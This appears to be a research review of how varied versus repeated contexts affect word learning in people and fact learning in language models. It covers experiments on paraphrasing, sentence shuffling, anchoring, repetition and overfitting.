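Activation returns to the new word more readily if its neighbours are also linked to one another. The clustering coefficient measures how interlinked they are. In its simplest version, it is the fraction of possible links between neighbours that exist. Four neighbours have six possible links, so if three exist, the coefficient is 0.5. Passages on a single topic share vocabulary, so they produced tighter clusters (0.249 on average, against 0.206 for six topics) and slightly more final activation (1.230 against 1.216).

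A second simulation used eight passages per word. In one version all eight were on the same topic, and in the other five were on one topic and three on another. This time the two-topic words ended with more activation, 1.807 against 1.748. Their clusters were still looser, but the words had more neighbours. Mak and colleagues think the five passages on one topic had made the clusters tight enough for the extra neighbours to help.

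They tested this in a second experiment with 40 new participants and twelve pseudowords. Everyone read each word in five passages on one topic, then in three more on either the same topic or a new one. This time participants recognised the words faster when the topic had changed, in 679 milliseconds against 700, and also did better on those words in the letter test. Their judgements of meaning did not clearly differ.

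Anchoring may not be what turned variety from a handicap into a help, because other things changed between the experiments too. The varied words appeared in two topics instead of six, and eight times instead of six. A little variety might help while a lot hurts, with or without an anchor. Mak and colleagues acknowledge this, though they point out that Johns, Dye and Jones found a benefit with five topics. The simulation offers no evidence that the stable context has to come first, because it ignores the order of the passages. It would give the same result if the two topics had alternated from the start.

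### A larger test of anchoring

Li and colleagues tested anchoring on a much larger scale and preregistered their predictions. They recruited 288 adults and analysed data from 278. They reused the eight invented verbs, the ten encounters per verb and the gap-filling test from the 2022 experiment. The first five sentences for each verb shared one topic. The next five either kept that topic or each had a new one.

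They predicted that, after anchoring, variety would improve recognition of the words and help even more in new topics than it had in 2022. It did neither. Participants recognised 92.1% of the varied verbs and 90.9% of the uniform ones, and the small difference in speed was not significant either. Guessing would score 12.5% on the gap-filling test, where the results, set beside those from 2022, were:

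| Training | Topics | Encounters in the familiar topic | Correct in the familiar topic | Correct in a new topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, uniform | 1 | 10 | 67.9% | 53.2% |
| 2022, varied from the start | 10 | 1 | 53.2% | 59.4% |
| Li, uniform | 1 | 10 | 69.2% | 53.8% |
| Li, anchored and then varied | 6 | 5 | 61.4% | 56.1% |

Participants were more accurate in the familiar topic when they had met a verb there more often. Accuracy in a new topic seems to rise with the number of topics in which they had met the verb, but those differences are small, and the 2.3-point gain after anchoring was not statistically significant. Anchoring did improve accuracy on varied verbs in the familiar topic, from 53.2% to 61.4%, which Li and colleagues attribute to participants having met them there five times instead of once.

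Anchoring also took up half of the ten encounters, which cut the number of topics from ten to six. Li and colleagues thought it more important to match the number of encounters, so a benefit from anchoring could have cancelled out the harm from having fewer topics. A cleaner test of order would give two groups the same ten sentences, with the five on one topic at the start for one group and scattered throughout for the other. Neither Mak nor Li included that comparison.

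Li and colleagues also checked whether the varied sentences gave better clues. They removed the verbs and asked twenty other people to guess what belonged in the gaps. On a scale from 0 to 1, the guesses were closer to the intended meaning for varied sentences (0.67) than for uniform ones (0.64). This difference is small, but it might still matter because the gain attributed to variety is also small.

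The type of misspelling may explain why the experiments disagree about recognition. Li's participants had to reject misspellings only one letter away from a real target, and took about 1,100 milliseconds to respond. Johns and Mak used misspellings that were less similar to the targets, and their participants took around 650 to 700 milliseconds. A general sense of familiarity is enough for this easier task, so having met a word in several topics may help there. Li and colleagues call this explanation speculative.

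### Where consistent contexts do better

In ordinary language, words that appear in more contexts tend to acquire more senses. *Harbour* can mean a refuge as well as a place for ships, while *dockyard* is used only in connection with ships. Hulme and colleagues avoided this problem by teaching the same content in both conditions. Their 100 adult participants learned eight names for invented products and creatures, each with five features. A *flam*, for instance, is a purple carrot that is a source of vitamins, can be made into crisps, grows well in Britain and is high in calories.

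Participants read about the flam in five paragraphs, each of which mentioned one of its features. The paragraphs either followed one woman's experiments with a vegan diet or described five unconnected scenes, such as a supermarket promotion and a mother feeding a toddler. People later recalled more features after reading the single story, but they recalled and recognized the word itself equally well after either version.

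This is strong evidence that a coherent setting can help people remember new content, because the content was the same in both conditions. The test covered only features the readers had already read about, so we can't tell which readers would have coped better with a flam in an unfamiliar situation.

A large study by Hills and colleagues found that toddlers learned words earlier if they heard them alongside many different words, but Roy and colleagues found the opposite in a detailed record of one child's life. To find out why these results conflicted, Unger, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *When is a word in good company for learning?*, analysed transcripts of speech to children in English, Spanish, French and German. They estimated the age at which half of children say each of several hundred words. They measured the diversity of a word's contexts in two ways, by counting the different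 words that appeared with it and by comparing the topics of the conversations it appeared in.

The two measures gave conflicting answers until Unger and colleagues properly corrected for word frequency. A common word appears alongside more different words simply because it comes up more often, but this relationship is not linear, so a linear correction can mistake some of the effect of frequency for an effect of variety. Once they allowed for the curve, both measures favoured consistent contexts. They note that a 2020 analysis by Hollis raised the same problem for studies of adult word recognition. The evidence is still correlational, since parents choose what to talk about and perhaps talk more consistently about things that are easy to learn.

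In a classroom experiment, Rosa, Tapia and Perea (2017), in *Contextual diversity facilitates learning new words in the classroom*, found that third-grade children learned new words better from texts on different subjects than from texts on a single subject. They were better at recalling and recognising the words, completing sentences with them, and matching them to pictures. This is evidence against the idea that beginners need consistency.

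Adults have shown a similar benefit. In *The effects of contextual diversity on incidental vocabulary learning*, Spanish speakers read pseudowords a fixed number of times, spread over one, two, four or eight texts in Spanish or English. Spreading the pseudowords over more texts led to better recall, recognition and matching of meanings.

### The average effect, and "slower at first, broader later"

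Because the results are so mixed, an average across studies is useful but needs careful interpretation. Chen, Miller and Ke (2026), in *The effect of contextual diversity on L1 and L2 word learning*, reviewed 20 studies of people learning words in a first or second language and found that varied contexts gave an average benefit of 0.44 standard deviations in behavioural tests. If scores follow a bell curve, the average learner with varied contexts would score higher than about 67% of learners with uniform ones. Eye-tracking measures differed by 0.37 to 0.75 standard deviations, which the reviewers interpret as a sign of heightened attention.

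The review examined how much the studies differed in how they defined and produced contextual diversity, and identified learners' age as a key influence on the size of the effect. It also found gaps in the research on cognitive differences that might explain why some learners gain more than others.

The average of 0.44 standard deviations depends on how many of the studies used each sort of test, and on how many compared variety with a sentence that participants had already read three times. It therefore does not show that varied reading will improve any particular kind of learning by that much. In the 2022 experiment, dividing each difference by the spread of scores gives a gain of roughly 0.19 in new topics and a loss of about 0.45 in familiar ones.

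Raviv and colleagues' account, in which variety slows learning at first and broadens it later, might explain the mixed results. They describe four kinds of variability. A child learning the word *dog*, for example, could see more dogs (numerosity), dogs of more breeds (heterogeneity), the same dalmatian in more places (situational diversity), or the same set of dogs in a more mixed order (scheduling). The flam paragraphs vary only the situation. The *invilled* sentences also come closer to varying what the word describes, since dust gathers by itself while a lawyer gathers statements on purpose.

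The evidence mostly supports the first half of the account. Pagán and Nation observed slower learning, and Mak's participants spent longer on the passages that changed topic (36.1 seconds on average, against 34.8) but learned less from them. Hulme's participants also recalled less from unconnected scenes. The classroom study is the clearest exception.

The second half of the claim has much less support. In the 2022 study, the gain in new topics appeared minutes after the training, in the same session as the loss in familiar topics, so it shows a difference between two tests rather than a disadvantage that became an advantage as learning progressed. Mak's second experiment fits better, but its benefit was in recognising words, which most people would not call broader learning.

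One study that followed the same learners for longer found no later benefit from varied reading. Chandy, Serrano Serrano and Pellicer-Sánchez (2024), in *The effect of context on the processing and learning of novel L2*, had second-language readers meet new words by rereading one text or by reading different texts. Rereading led to faster processing and better scores at first. By the delayed test, the rereaders had lost their lead, but the readers of different texts had not overtaken them.

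### How far the comparison with language models goes

Raviv and colleagues draw a parallel with machine learning. Developers of image-recognition systems often rotate, recolour or partly cover their training pictures, say of a fox. According to Raviv and colleagues, this slows learning at first but improves recognition of new pictures, because the system learns which features matter. A change of topic helps a reader in a slightly different way, because reading that debts can "invill" reveals something about the verb, whereas the colour of a picture reveals nothing about what a fox is.

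The human results give reason to expect that variety will sometimes make a language model do worse on familiar material, but they are weak evidence of how large the harm or benefit will be. Adults who learn *invilled* already know what accumulating is and only need to learn a new word for it, whereas a model trained on the Zorvathine sentence has to learn a fact that exists nowhere else. The flam experiment is closer to the model's situation, and there the single story led to better results, though only on recall.

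Varied reading may also help people for reasons that don't apply to models. If people learn more from varied sentences because repeated ones bore them, that is no reason to expect the same of a model, which processes every training example it receives. Alternatively, a new topic may prompt readers to recall the earlier one, and recalling it may strengthen the memory. Pagán and Nation found that practice at retrieving words helped when participants had met them in diverse contexts. Ordinary training on a text has no obvious equivalent of that practice.

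Human readers did worse on familiar topics after varied reading, but variety does not always have this drawback. In the fruit-fly experiments in *Spacing effect improves generalization in biological and artificial systems*, the benefit of varying the flow rate was still present 24 hours later, and the flies' memory of the original odour did not suffer. None of this research bears directly on conduct. The human participants learned what words mean, and nobody had to apply a rule when they could gain by breaking it.

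The designs of these word-learning experiments apply to models better than their numerical results do. An experimenter can test a model in both familiar and new contexts after the same number of exposures, and can compare varied training against both different texts on one topic and exact copies. Presenting the same texts in two orders would test anchoring without changing the number of topics. A participant can learn perhaps a dozen words in a session, but a model can learn hundreds of invented facts, enough to show whether a gain holds across most of them or comes from a few.

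## How varied wording changes the way a language model stores a fact

Much of the case for varying the text that teaches a language model a fact goes back to *Physics of Language Models*, in which Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. They wanted to find out how a model comes to answer a question such as where Abraham Lincoln was born. It might have extracted the answer from a biography, or its training data might have included the same question and answer. They used invented data because it is hard to tell which happened with a model trained on web text.

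### From biographies to questions

The basic experiment has five steps:

1. Give each person a unique name and six attributes: birth date, birth city, university, major, employer, and the city where the employer has its headquarters. The first five are random and independent, so a model can't infer one from general knowledge of another.
2. Write a six-sentence biography of each person, with one sentence per attribute, picking each sentence from about 50 templates.
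3. Pretrain a model with 124 million weights on the biographies until it predicts the attributes in them almost perfectly.
4. Fine-tune the model on questions and answers about half of the people, such as "Which company did Anya Briar Forger work for?"
5. Ask the same six questions about the other half, and count only exact answers as correct.

The fine-tuning shows the model what the questions look like and what sort of answer to give. But the answers for the second half of the people appear only in their biographies, so the final test measures knowledge extraction.

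In the simplest dataset, each person has one biography, and the attributes always come in the same order. Anya Briar Forger's biography gives her birth date (October 2, 1996), birthplace (Princeton), university (MIT), major (communications), employer (Meta Platforms) and work location (Menlo Park). In other datasets, Allen-Zhu and Li reworded the sentences, shuffled them, or did both.

Every run on these datasets lasted 80,000 training steps, or about 540 passes through the simplest dataset. With five biographies per person, the model still trains on a biography of Anya about 540 times, but on each version only about 108 times. The exposure count therefore stays roughly the same while the contextual diversity rises from 1 to 5.

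| Biographies per person | Wording | Sentence order | Accuracy on held-out people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One version | Same for everyone | 9.7% |
| 1 | One version | One random order per person | 4.4% |
| 5 | One version | Five random orders | About 70% |
| 5 | Five versions | Same for everyone | 41% |
| 5 | Five versions | A random order for each | 96.6% |

### What each comparison isolates

The model in the first row had memorized its training text and predicted the first token of each attribute with more than 99% accuracy. Full fine-tuning could also teach it to answer questions about the first half of the people nearly perfectly, but it got only 9.7% of the answers right for the other half. More than half of that score came from birth dates, which always appeared straight after the name. It got 33% of those right. A model more than five times as large, pretrained for 1,350 passes,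 also failed.

Five rewordings raised accuracy from 9.7% to 41% when the sentence order stayed the same (first and fourth rows). Shuffling each person's sentences without rewording them produced a gain about twice as large (first and third rows), although people often cite this work as evidence for paraphrasing. Translating biographies into French also raised accuracy, to about 40%.

In the second row, the dataset is varied as a whole, but each person's facts appear in only one order. Each of the 100,000 people gets one random order, so the dataset covers all 720 possible orders many times. Accuracy fell to 4.4%, probably because birth dates were no longer always next to the name.

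### Why a model can recite a fact but not answer a question about it

In the simplest dataset, the model predicts the sentence about Anya's job from text that contains her name, birth date, birth city, university and major. The 67,200 possible birth dates and 200 possible birth cities make about 13.4 million combinations. The chance that anyone else in the dataset shares both with Anya is less than 1%. Together, her birth date and birth city therefore identify her about as well as her name does.

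The model can thus learn that the person born in Princeton on October 2, 1996 works for Meta without connecting Meta to the name Anya Briar Forger. That is enough to recite the biography perfectly, but it doesn't help the model answer the question about her employer, which contains her name but none of the other details.

Shuffling the sentences removes this shortcut, because the sentence about Meta sometimes comes first, when the model has only the name to work from. Rewording alone doesn't remove it, because the date and the city still come before Meta in every version, even if "was born on" becomes "came into this world on". In terms of the toy model of accidental cues, a fixed order makes the earlier attributes cues that are present in every context. With five random orders, the chance that a given attribute comes before the employer every time is 1 in 32.

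### Looking for the employer inside the network

Allen-Zhu and Li tested this explanation with probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read information from a network's internal activity. They froze a pretrained model, gave it a biography and examined its final layer at six points, each just before one of the attributes. At each point, they trained a linear classifier (with a small adjustment to the model's input layer) to predict the attributes still to come. If the classifier can predict the employer at the first point, the model must have connected the employer to the name, because it has not yet read any of the attributes.

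With one biography per person, the probe identified the employer about 2% of the time at the first point, hardly better than always guessing the most common employer. Accuracy stayed that low until the token just before the employer, where it jumped to nearly 100%. With five reworded and shuffled biographies per person, accuracy was nearly 100% from the first point.

The results from the intermediate datasets fit the explanation well, with one exception. After five shuffles without rewording, the probe predicted the first token of the employer's name 97% of the time at the first point, compared with 5.5% after five rewordings without shuffling. For birth city, which has only the birth date before it in the fixed order, accuracy reached 45% with rewording alone. The exception is that the probe predicted only 58% of birth cities after five shuffles, which should stop birth cities from depending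 on the other attributes just as they do for employers.

A third change, which added no extra versions of the biographies, was to replace each "she" with Anya's full name, so that the name also appeared in the sentence about her job. With one biography per person in the fixed order, Allen-Zhu and Li found that this raised the probe's accuracy for employers to a little over 50% before the model reached that sentence. Placing a name beside a fact can therefore help the model connect the two even without variety.

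They also gave the models only a person's name and trained a classifier to predict the person's attributes from that. Across the datasets, the classifier's accuracy correlated closely with how well the models answered questions after fine-tuning. This is a correlation, but together with the changes at specific points in the biography, it is good evidence that extraction depends on the link between name and attribute.

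The problem also occurs in models that use the text on both sides of a word. Allen-Zhu and Li trained a model similar to BERT, an older type of language model that uses this text to fill in missing words. It did well on birth dates and majors but struggled with the other attributes, even when the biographies were varied. They suggest that the best clue to a missing "Bellevue" is the "WA" beside it, so the model connects the city to the state and not to the person. Varying the sentences around "Bellevue, WA" doesn't change this clue, because the two words stay together.

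### How varied data about some people helps with others

Real training data contains many accounts of a celebrity's life but perhaps only one of a local official's. To imitate this imbalance, Allen-Zhu and Li added another 100,000 people with five reworded and shuffled biographies each. The original 100,000 kept one biography in one random order, the condition that had produced 4.4%. They then fine-tuned the model only on questions about the new "celebrities".

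Accuracy on the original people rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, although their biographies stayed the same. With more natural biographies written by Llama, an existing language model, accuracy rose from 10.0% to 76.3%. Probes confirmed that the model now connected these people's attributes more directly to their names.

A model can apparently learn a general way of storing facts about people from those described in varied wording, then use it for everyone else. Each fact may therefore not need its own varied wording, although the earlier comparisons seemed to suggest that it did. If so, a developer could reword only some of the documents in a collection and still make the others more useful.

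The added text has to resemble the other biographies, though. When half of the training text came from Wikipedia and books instead of celebrity biographies, the model's English improved but it still struggled to extract the biographical facts. Celebrity biographies also helped less when they were formatted differently from the other biographies, for example when only the sentences in the celebrity biographies were shuffled. So it is unclear how much varied biographies would help a model store other kinds of facts, such as the melting point of a metal.

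In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) offer a plausible account of how this transfer works. They trained models on similar biographies and tested them on facts about each person, using sentence templates the models had never seen used for that person. At first the models learned only general statistics, such as which cities are common. Their performance then plateaued before they began to learn facts about individuals.

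During this plateau, the models were developing the attention patterns they needed to look up a fact. Attention determines how much each earlier token influences the current prediction, and the models gradually gave more weight to the person's name. When Zucchet and colleagues trained a new model using attention patterns copied from one that had already passed the plateau, the new model had no plateau.

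This suggests that models learn a way to look up facts about people once, then reuse it. As we would expect if so, the plateau was shorter when some people appeared much more often than others. But those people appeared in more text as well as more varied text, so this doesn't show that variety shortened the plateau. Too much imbalance also led to overfitting, where the model fitted the frequent people's biographies too closely.

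### When one biography is enough

Allen-Zhu and Li claim in their abstract that a model can reliably extract knowledge only if the training text has been "sufficiently augmented" with paraphrases, shuffled sentences or translations. Their first experiment is an exception. They pretrained the model on every biography together with the questions about half of the people, instead of saving those questions for fine-tuning. When each person had one biography with its sentences in a fixed order, the model correctly answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half. When Llama wrote the biographies, the figure was 77.7%.

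A model can therefore learn to extract a fact without seeing it worded in different ways. Models pretrained on biographies with fixed wording fail to extract the facts when the questions come after pretraining, but succeed when the questions are included from the start.

Variety may still have played a part, because half of the people appeared both in a biography and in a set of questions, which are very different formats. The model never saw questions about the people it was tested on, but it saw many about others, much as it had seen varied biographies of celebrities. In both cases, some people's facts appeared in several forms, and the benefit spread to people whose facts appeared in only one.

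These results all fit a narrower claim, that training has to reward the model for producing a person's attributes from the name alone. Shuffled biographies and questions both do this directly. Rewording in a fixed order does it less well, and repeating the full name partly does it, even without any variety. Variety matters here because it removes other cues the model could use instead of the name, so it should help most when it disrupts the ones the model would otherwise rely on.

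In mixed training, the model learned in an unusual order. It first learned the answers to the questions in its training set, then used them to learn the same people's biographies, and only later learned to answer questions about everyone else. Allen-Zhu and Li compare this to "studying to pass the test". Mixed training also needed many questions, which made up about 80% of the training text. Accuracy fell when the share of questions was smaller, especially when the biographies were less varied. Allen-Zhu and Li note that, by comparison, only 2% of the original Llama model's training text came from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange.

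Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison in *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models*, fine-tuning three existing models with 2.8 to 4 billion weights on biographies of 10,000 invented people. Training on biographies mixed with questions beat training on biographies first and questions second by more than 38 percentage points, even though both methods taught the models to reproduce the biographies.

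They then compared a model's internal state just before it stated a fact in a biography with its state just before it answered a question about the same fact. For one attribute, the person's job, the two states were similar enough for successful recall in 76% of cases after mixed training, but only 20% after two-stage training. Under mixed training, the updates from biographies and from questions also pushed these states in much the same direction.

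Another test points to the same shortcut that Allen-Zhu and Li found. Zhang and colleagues cut the biographies down to the person's name and the words introducing the job, then trained a classifier to predict the job from the model's internal state. After mixed training, the classifier kept 82% of the accuracy it had with the full preceding text, compared with only 48% after two-stage training. The two-stage models therefore relied much more on the rest of the biography.

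### What small models can show about large ones

The models in the original experiments were tiny by current standards and were trained only on biographies. This kept the comparisons clean, but real models are rarely trained this way. Web text contains many facts in several forms, along with many questions and answers. If varied data about some people helps a model extract facts about others, a model trained on web text should be able to extract some facts that appeared in only one document.

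Training on articles and then on questions can work in a larger model, though it failed almost completely in the small ones. In *Instruction-tuned Language Models are Better Knowledge Learners*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2 on Wikipedia articles about films from 2023, most of which were new to it. The 70-billion-weight version answered 17.2% of questions about the films correctly before this training, and 46.4% after training on the articles and then on questions about other articles. They think Llama-2 had already learned to retrieve facts through questions during pretraining.

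The training order still mattered, but its effect was smaller. Mixing the articles and questions raised accuracy to 57.1%. Accuracy reached 62.7% when training started with questions about other articles, then combined those questions with the articles, and only then introduced the new films. Order therefore affects a much larger model in the same direction as in Allen-Zhu and Li's result, but without the near-total failure.

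Allen-Zhu and Li report similar results from follow-up experiments with up to 20 million invented people and models with a billion weights, so size alone doesn't explain the difference. A model's earlier training data seems to matter more, at least in this range.

Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report on a model with a trillion weights, includes a test of rewording at a much larger scale. Starting from an early version of the model, the team compared three ways of training on the same Wikipedia text and measured accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions:

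| Training text | Passes | SimpleQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 23.76% |
| One rewording | 10 | 27.39% |
| Ten rewordings | 1 | 28.94% |

In every row of the table, the model is trained on each article ten times. Ten different rewordings beat ten copies of the original by 5.2 points, and a single rewording repeated ten times beat them by 3.6. If that rewording replaced the original text, as the table implies, variety doesn't explain the 3.6 points. The rewording may have been clearer than the original, or closer to the way questions are phrased. Only the remaining 1.6 points come from using ten versions instead of one, and even that gain is uncertain because the report gives no margin of error.

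Finished models still show a milder form of the gap between reciting and answering. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if a model could supply it after reading the passage preceding it in the article. They counted it as known only if the model could also answer four questions about it without that passage. The questions used two phrasings and ran in both directions, asking for example where Oasis played its first gig and which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

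The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had encoded 95–98% of the facts but failed to directly recall a quarter to a third of them. Like the small biography models, they could often complete a fact when given its original context but failed when asked about it without that context.

The gap was larger for obscure facts. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most visited pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited. Among the encoded facts, it could directly recall 84.6% of the popular ones but only 63.3% of the obscure ones. This would be expected if facts that appear in fewer contexts are harder to extract. But popular facts also appear more often, and page views are only a rough guide to both the diversity of contexts and the number of exposures. The comparison can't separate the effects of the two, a problem psychologists also had with common words.

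Two other findings limit the comparison with the biography experiments. Rephrasing a question made no significant difference to these models, whereas reversing it usually did. Changing the wording, the mildest test of robustness, may therefore no longer reveal much about strong models. When models could reason before answering, those designed for reasoning recovered 40–65% of the encoded facts that they had failed to recall directly. So a model may still be able to recall a fact it has stored awkwardly, but with extra computation.

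Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) present a more direct challenge in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* They inserted passages about invented subjects into the pretraining of models with 1 and 7 billion weights. In the larger model, ten identical copies and ten paraphrases led to similar improvements by the end of training. However, they measured the probability the model gave to the right words, and did not fine-tune it to answer questions.

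Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, attribute much of the disagreement to batch size, the number of text sequences a model processes before each update to its weights. Chang and colleagues used 2,048 sequences per batch, and Allen-Zhu and Li used 96. Lee and colleagues found that paraphrases helped models with at least 7 billion weights when batches were small, largely by preventing overfitting. Large batches contain more unrelated text, which also prevents overfitting, so paraphrasing helps less. This can't be the full explanation, since Allen-Zhu and Li's batches contained only biographies and their models had no earlier training.

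Lee and colleagues also compared paraphrases with rewrites in other formats. They took 36 recent scientific papers, legal opinions and medical case reports and had a model rewrite each as a blog post, a textbook chapter and a set of questions and answers. In one experiment, they continued pretraining a 7-billion-parameter model with batches of 1,024 sequences, using the same total number of tokens about the documents in each condition. On multiple-choice questions about stated facts, the model scored 37.2% after training on repeated copies, 37.5% after copies mixed with nine paraphrases, and 42.3% after the blog posts, chapters and question sets alone. On questions that required an inference, the scores were 42.1%, 41.7% and 50.9%.

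So paraphrasing added almost nothing in this setting, but changing the kind of text clearly helped. The new texts contained the exact answers less often than the originals did, so the gain didn't come from seeing those answers more often. But the new texts also explained the material and put it in a wider context, so some of the gain may come from the added explanation rather than the variety.

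## When variation slows learning and repetition does as well

The biography experiments trained models for hundreds of passes over the same people, so a model that learned slowly from varied text had time to catch up. Most training is much shorter. When the number of updates is fixed, a developer can use the next thousand for new contexts or for another pass through the old ones. Either choice can waste updates, because models can take longer to learn from varied text, and repeated text can stop helping or even do harm.

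### A hundred facts in ten templates

Behnia and colleagues measured how much variety slows learning, using very small four-layer models and an artificial language of 203 tokens. Two hundred tokens form 100 source–target pairs, which stand in for facts, and the other three are filler. Each 50-token training sequence contains one source in the first half and its target in the second, and the rest is filler.

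The ten templates differed in filler statistics (how likely each filler token is to follow another), the positions of the source and target, or both.

Behnia and colleagues then varied how many templates each pair appeared in, from one (10%) to nine (90%). Each model trained for 30,000 updates of 64 sequences, so it saw every pair about 19,000 times regardless of the level of variety. Those exposures all used the same template at the lowest level and were spread over nine templates, about 2,100 in each, at the highest.

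To test recall, they gave the model the first half of a sequence, including the source, and had it write the second half. They counted an answer as correct only if it contained the right target and no other fact token.

When a pair appeared in a familiar template, every model eventually reached perfect recall, though more variety made this take longer. The results for new combinations of pair and template depended on how the templates differed:

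| What differs between templates | Each pair in one or two templates | Each pair in nine templates |
|---|---|---|
| Filler statistics | Recall succeeds after a slight delay | Recall succeeds, but slowly |
| Positions | Recall fails severely | Recall succeeds after a modest delay |
| Both | Recall fails | Recall succeeds, but slowly |

Low variety did little harm in the first row because the target always belonged in the same place, even in new templates, so the model could still rely on that place. A feature that never varies in training hurts performance only if it changes in the test.

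Too little variety affected the models' predictions of the filler as well as the facts. When the filler statistics differed between templates and each pair appeared in only one or two templates, prolonged training made the models worse at predicting the filler in new combinations.

The best level of variety depended on how long the models had trained. After about 3,000 updates, models trained with intermediate variety had the best recall in new templates. By 16,000 updates, the most varied runs had made up for their slow start. Further training barely helped the least varied runs, except where the positions were fixed.

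Poor recall followed a different pattern depending on whether the data had too little variety or training had stopped too early. When low variety was the problem, recall was nearly perfect in familiar templates and poor in new ones. A developer who sees this pattern may need different data. When a highly varied run was merely unfinished, recall was poor in both familiar and new templates, and a developer who sees this should probably train for longer.

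Ten-layer models learned in fewer updates than four-layer or one-layer models, but they still failed to recall facts in new templates when variety was lowest.

### Why Behnia and colleagues blame optimization

A network might fail to generalize because it lacks the capacity to represent a general solution, or because optimization never reaches one. Behnia and colleagues argue for the second explanation. The same network succeeds when its training data is varied, so it has enough capacity. The weights it learns from varied data would also fit the low-variety data perfectly, but so would other weights that don't generalize, and low-variety training ends up with those instead.

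They tested this by moving parts of trained models. The last layer of a language model, the unembedding layer, turns the model's internal state into a prediction of the next token. They took a model trained at the 10% level, froze the earlier layers, and retrained the last layer on highly varied data. Recall in new templates hardly improved, so the earlier layers must have lacked something the last layer needed.

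In the reverse experiment, the researchers froze the earlier layers of a model trained at the 90% level and trained an unembedding layer on only low-variety data. The resulting model performed perfectly. When they let the earlier layers keep training on the low-variety data too, performance fell. Varied training can therefore teach a model something general that later, narrower training damages.

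Using the version in which both positions and filler statistics differed, they also copied parts of the varied model into a new one, then trained the rest on low-variety data. Copying either the token embeddings, which represent each input token as a list of numbers, or the attention patterns was enough to fix the placement of facts and greatly improve the filler. Neither restored factual recall unless the unembedding layer was copied too, and copying the unembedding layer alone did not help.

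The unembedding layer also seems to be why high variety slows learning. When the researchers copied this layer from a well-trained model and kept it fixed, recall improved at about the same pace whether each pair appeared in five templates or nine.

The transplants are good evidence that capacity isn't the obstacle, but calling the obstacle "optimization" slightly understates the role of the data. At the 10% level, a model sees each fact in only one template, and nothing in its training indicates that the fact should hold elsewhere. A better optimizer could still settle on a solution that ties facts to templates, because that solution has the same training loss as one that doesn't.

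### Repeating people without repeating text

Varying how a fact appears delays learning, and so does increasing the number of facts. Zucchet and colleagues observed a plateau before models learned about individual people, and it grew longer almost in proportion to the number of people in the data. With more people, each one appears less often, so the model takes longer to learn that birthplaces and employers belong to particular names.

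To find the imbalance that shortened the plateau most, Zucchet and colleagues ranked the people and made the frequency of the person at rank *n* proportional to

1 / *n*^α

where α controls the imbalance. If α is 0, everyone appears equally often. If α is 0.7, the first person appears about 25 times as often as the hundredth. The plateau was shortest with α between 0.6 and 0.8, whatever the total number of people, and became longer again when the imbalance was greater.

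An uneven distribution becomes a disadvantage once the model has learned how to look up facts about people. Every person counts equally towards its total knowledge, so the people who appear rarely in the training data limit that total. Zucchet and colleagues therefore trained on a subset of people first and then on everyone equally. When there were many people to learn, the model stored more knowledge this way than with an even distribution throughout or a fixed uneven one.

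This schedule resembles anchoring in human word learning, where a reader meets a new word in one familiar topic before its contexts vary. But the models never saw the same biography twice, because the researchers drew new sentence templates and a new order each time. Their result supports repeating the same *people* early in training, but is not evidence for or against repeating the same text.

The early evidence on exact repetition came from mathematics. In *Emergent properties with repeated examples*, Charton and Kempe (2024) trained models to find greatest common divisors, multiply in modular arithmetic and compute the eigenvalues of matrices. For a fixed number of training steps, models trained on small sets of repeated examples performed better than those trained on larger sets used once. Mixing a small repeated set with ordinary sampling from the rest of the data also sped up learning.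 Zucchet and colleagues note that learning on these tasks also plateaus many times, and suggest that repetition may help by shortening the plateaus.

### What happens after twenty exposures

Repetition eventually stops helping. Lee and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on six documents, filling the rest of each batch of 64 sequences with ordinary pretraining text. When they repeated the documents word for word, the model got better at predicting inferences from them for about 20 exposures, then levelled off and got sharply worse. When they rotated through the original and nine paraphrases, the model kept improving for about 40 exposures.

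Forty exposures to ten versions is only about four per version. If a paraphrase were as good as an entirely new text, the model should have tolerated something closer to 200 exposures, so a paraphrase seems to count as a partial repeat. (This is a rough calculation, since nothing guarantees that the limit would grow in proportion to the number of versions.)

The decline after 20 exposures is overfitting. Paraphrases probably help by delaying it, because larger batches had a similar effect. At 256 sequences per batch, the model trained on identical copies did nearly as well on inferences as the one trained on paraphrases.

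The extra unrelated text in a larger batch can largely replace paraphrases, even though it doesn't put the document's facts into any new context. This suggests that variety lets training continue for longer before overfitting sets in, as well as removing accidental cues. The timing fits this explanation, since the advantage of paraphrases appeared once the unvaried copies had begun to do harm.

Overfitting explains the results for inferences better than those for stated facts. With unvaried copies, larger batches barely improved factual recall, yet paraphrases did improve it in small batches. Lee and colleagues think this is because the test reworded each fact as a self-contained statement, so memorizing the original sentence helped less. That explanation seems closer to the biography experiments, where varied text made a fact less tied to the text around it. At 256 sequences per batch, however,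 unvaried copies produced better factual recall than paraphrases.

Training on paraphrases slightly harmed a model with 1 billion weights, and it doesn't seem to protect larger models by changing their weights less. In the main experiment, it changed the weights of the feed-forward layers, where much of a model's factual knowledge is thought to be stored, more than training on repeated originals did.

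Repetition during pretraining can also harm a model's general ability. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) kept exact repeats at 10% of the training tokens and varied the number of documents being repeated, from a large pool repeated a few times to a tiny pool repeated thousands of times.

Models did worst on unseen text after an intermediate number of repeats. For a model with 344 million weights, the most damaging repeat count was somewhere around 100 to 155, at which it did only as well as a model trained with 67% of the compute and no repetition. For a model a tenth of that size, the worst count was about 1,400.

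Chudnovsky and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between memorizing the repeated documents and learning patterns that apply elsewhere, and show that a simple linear regression with duplicated data has a similar peak. A tiny pool presumably takes little capacity to memorize, and a large pool repeated a few times is much like fresh text. A mid-sized pool is worst because it contains a lot to memorize and is repeated often enough that the model memorizes it.

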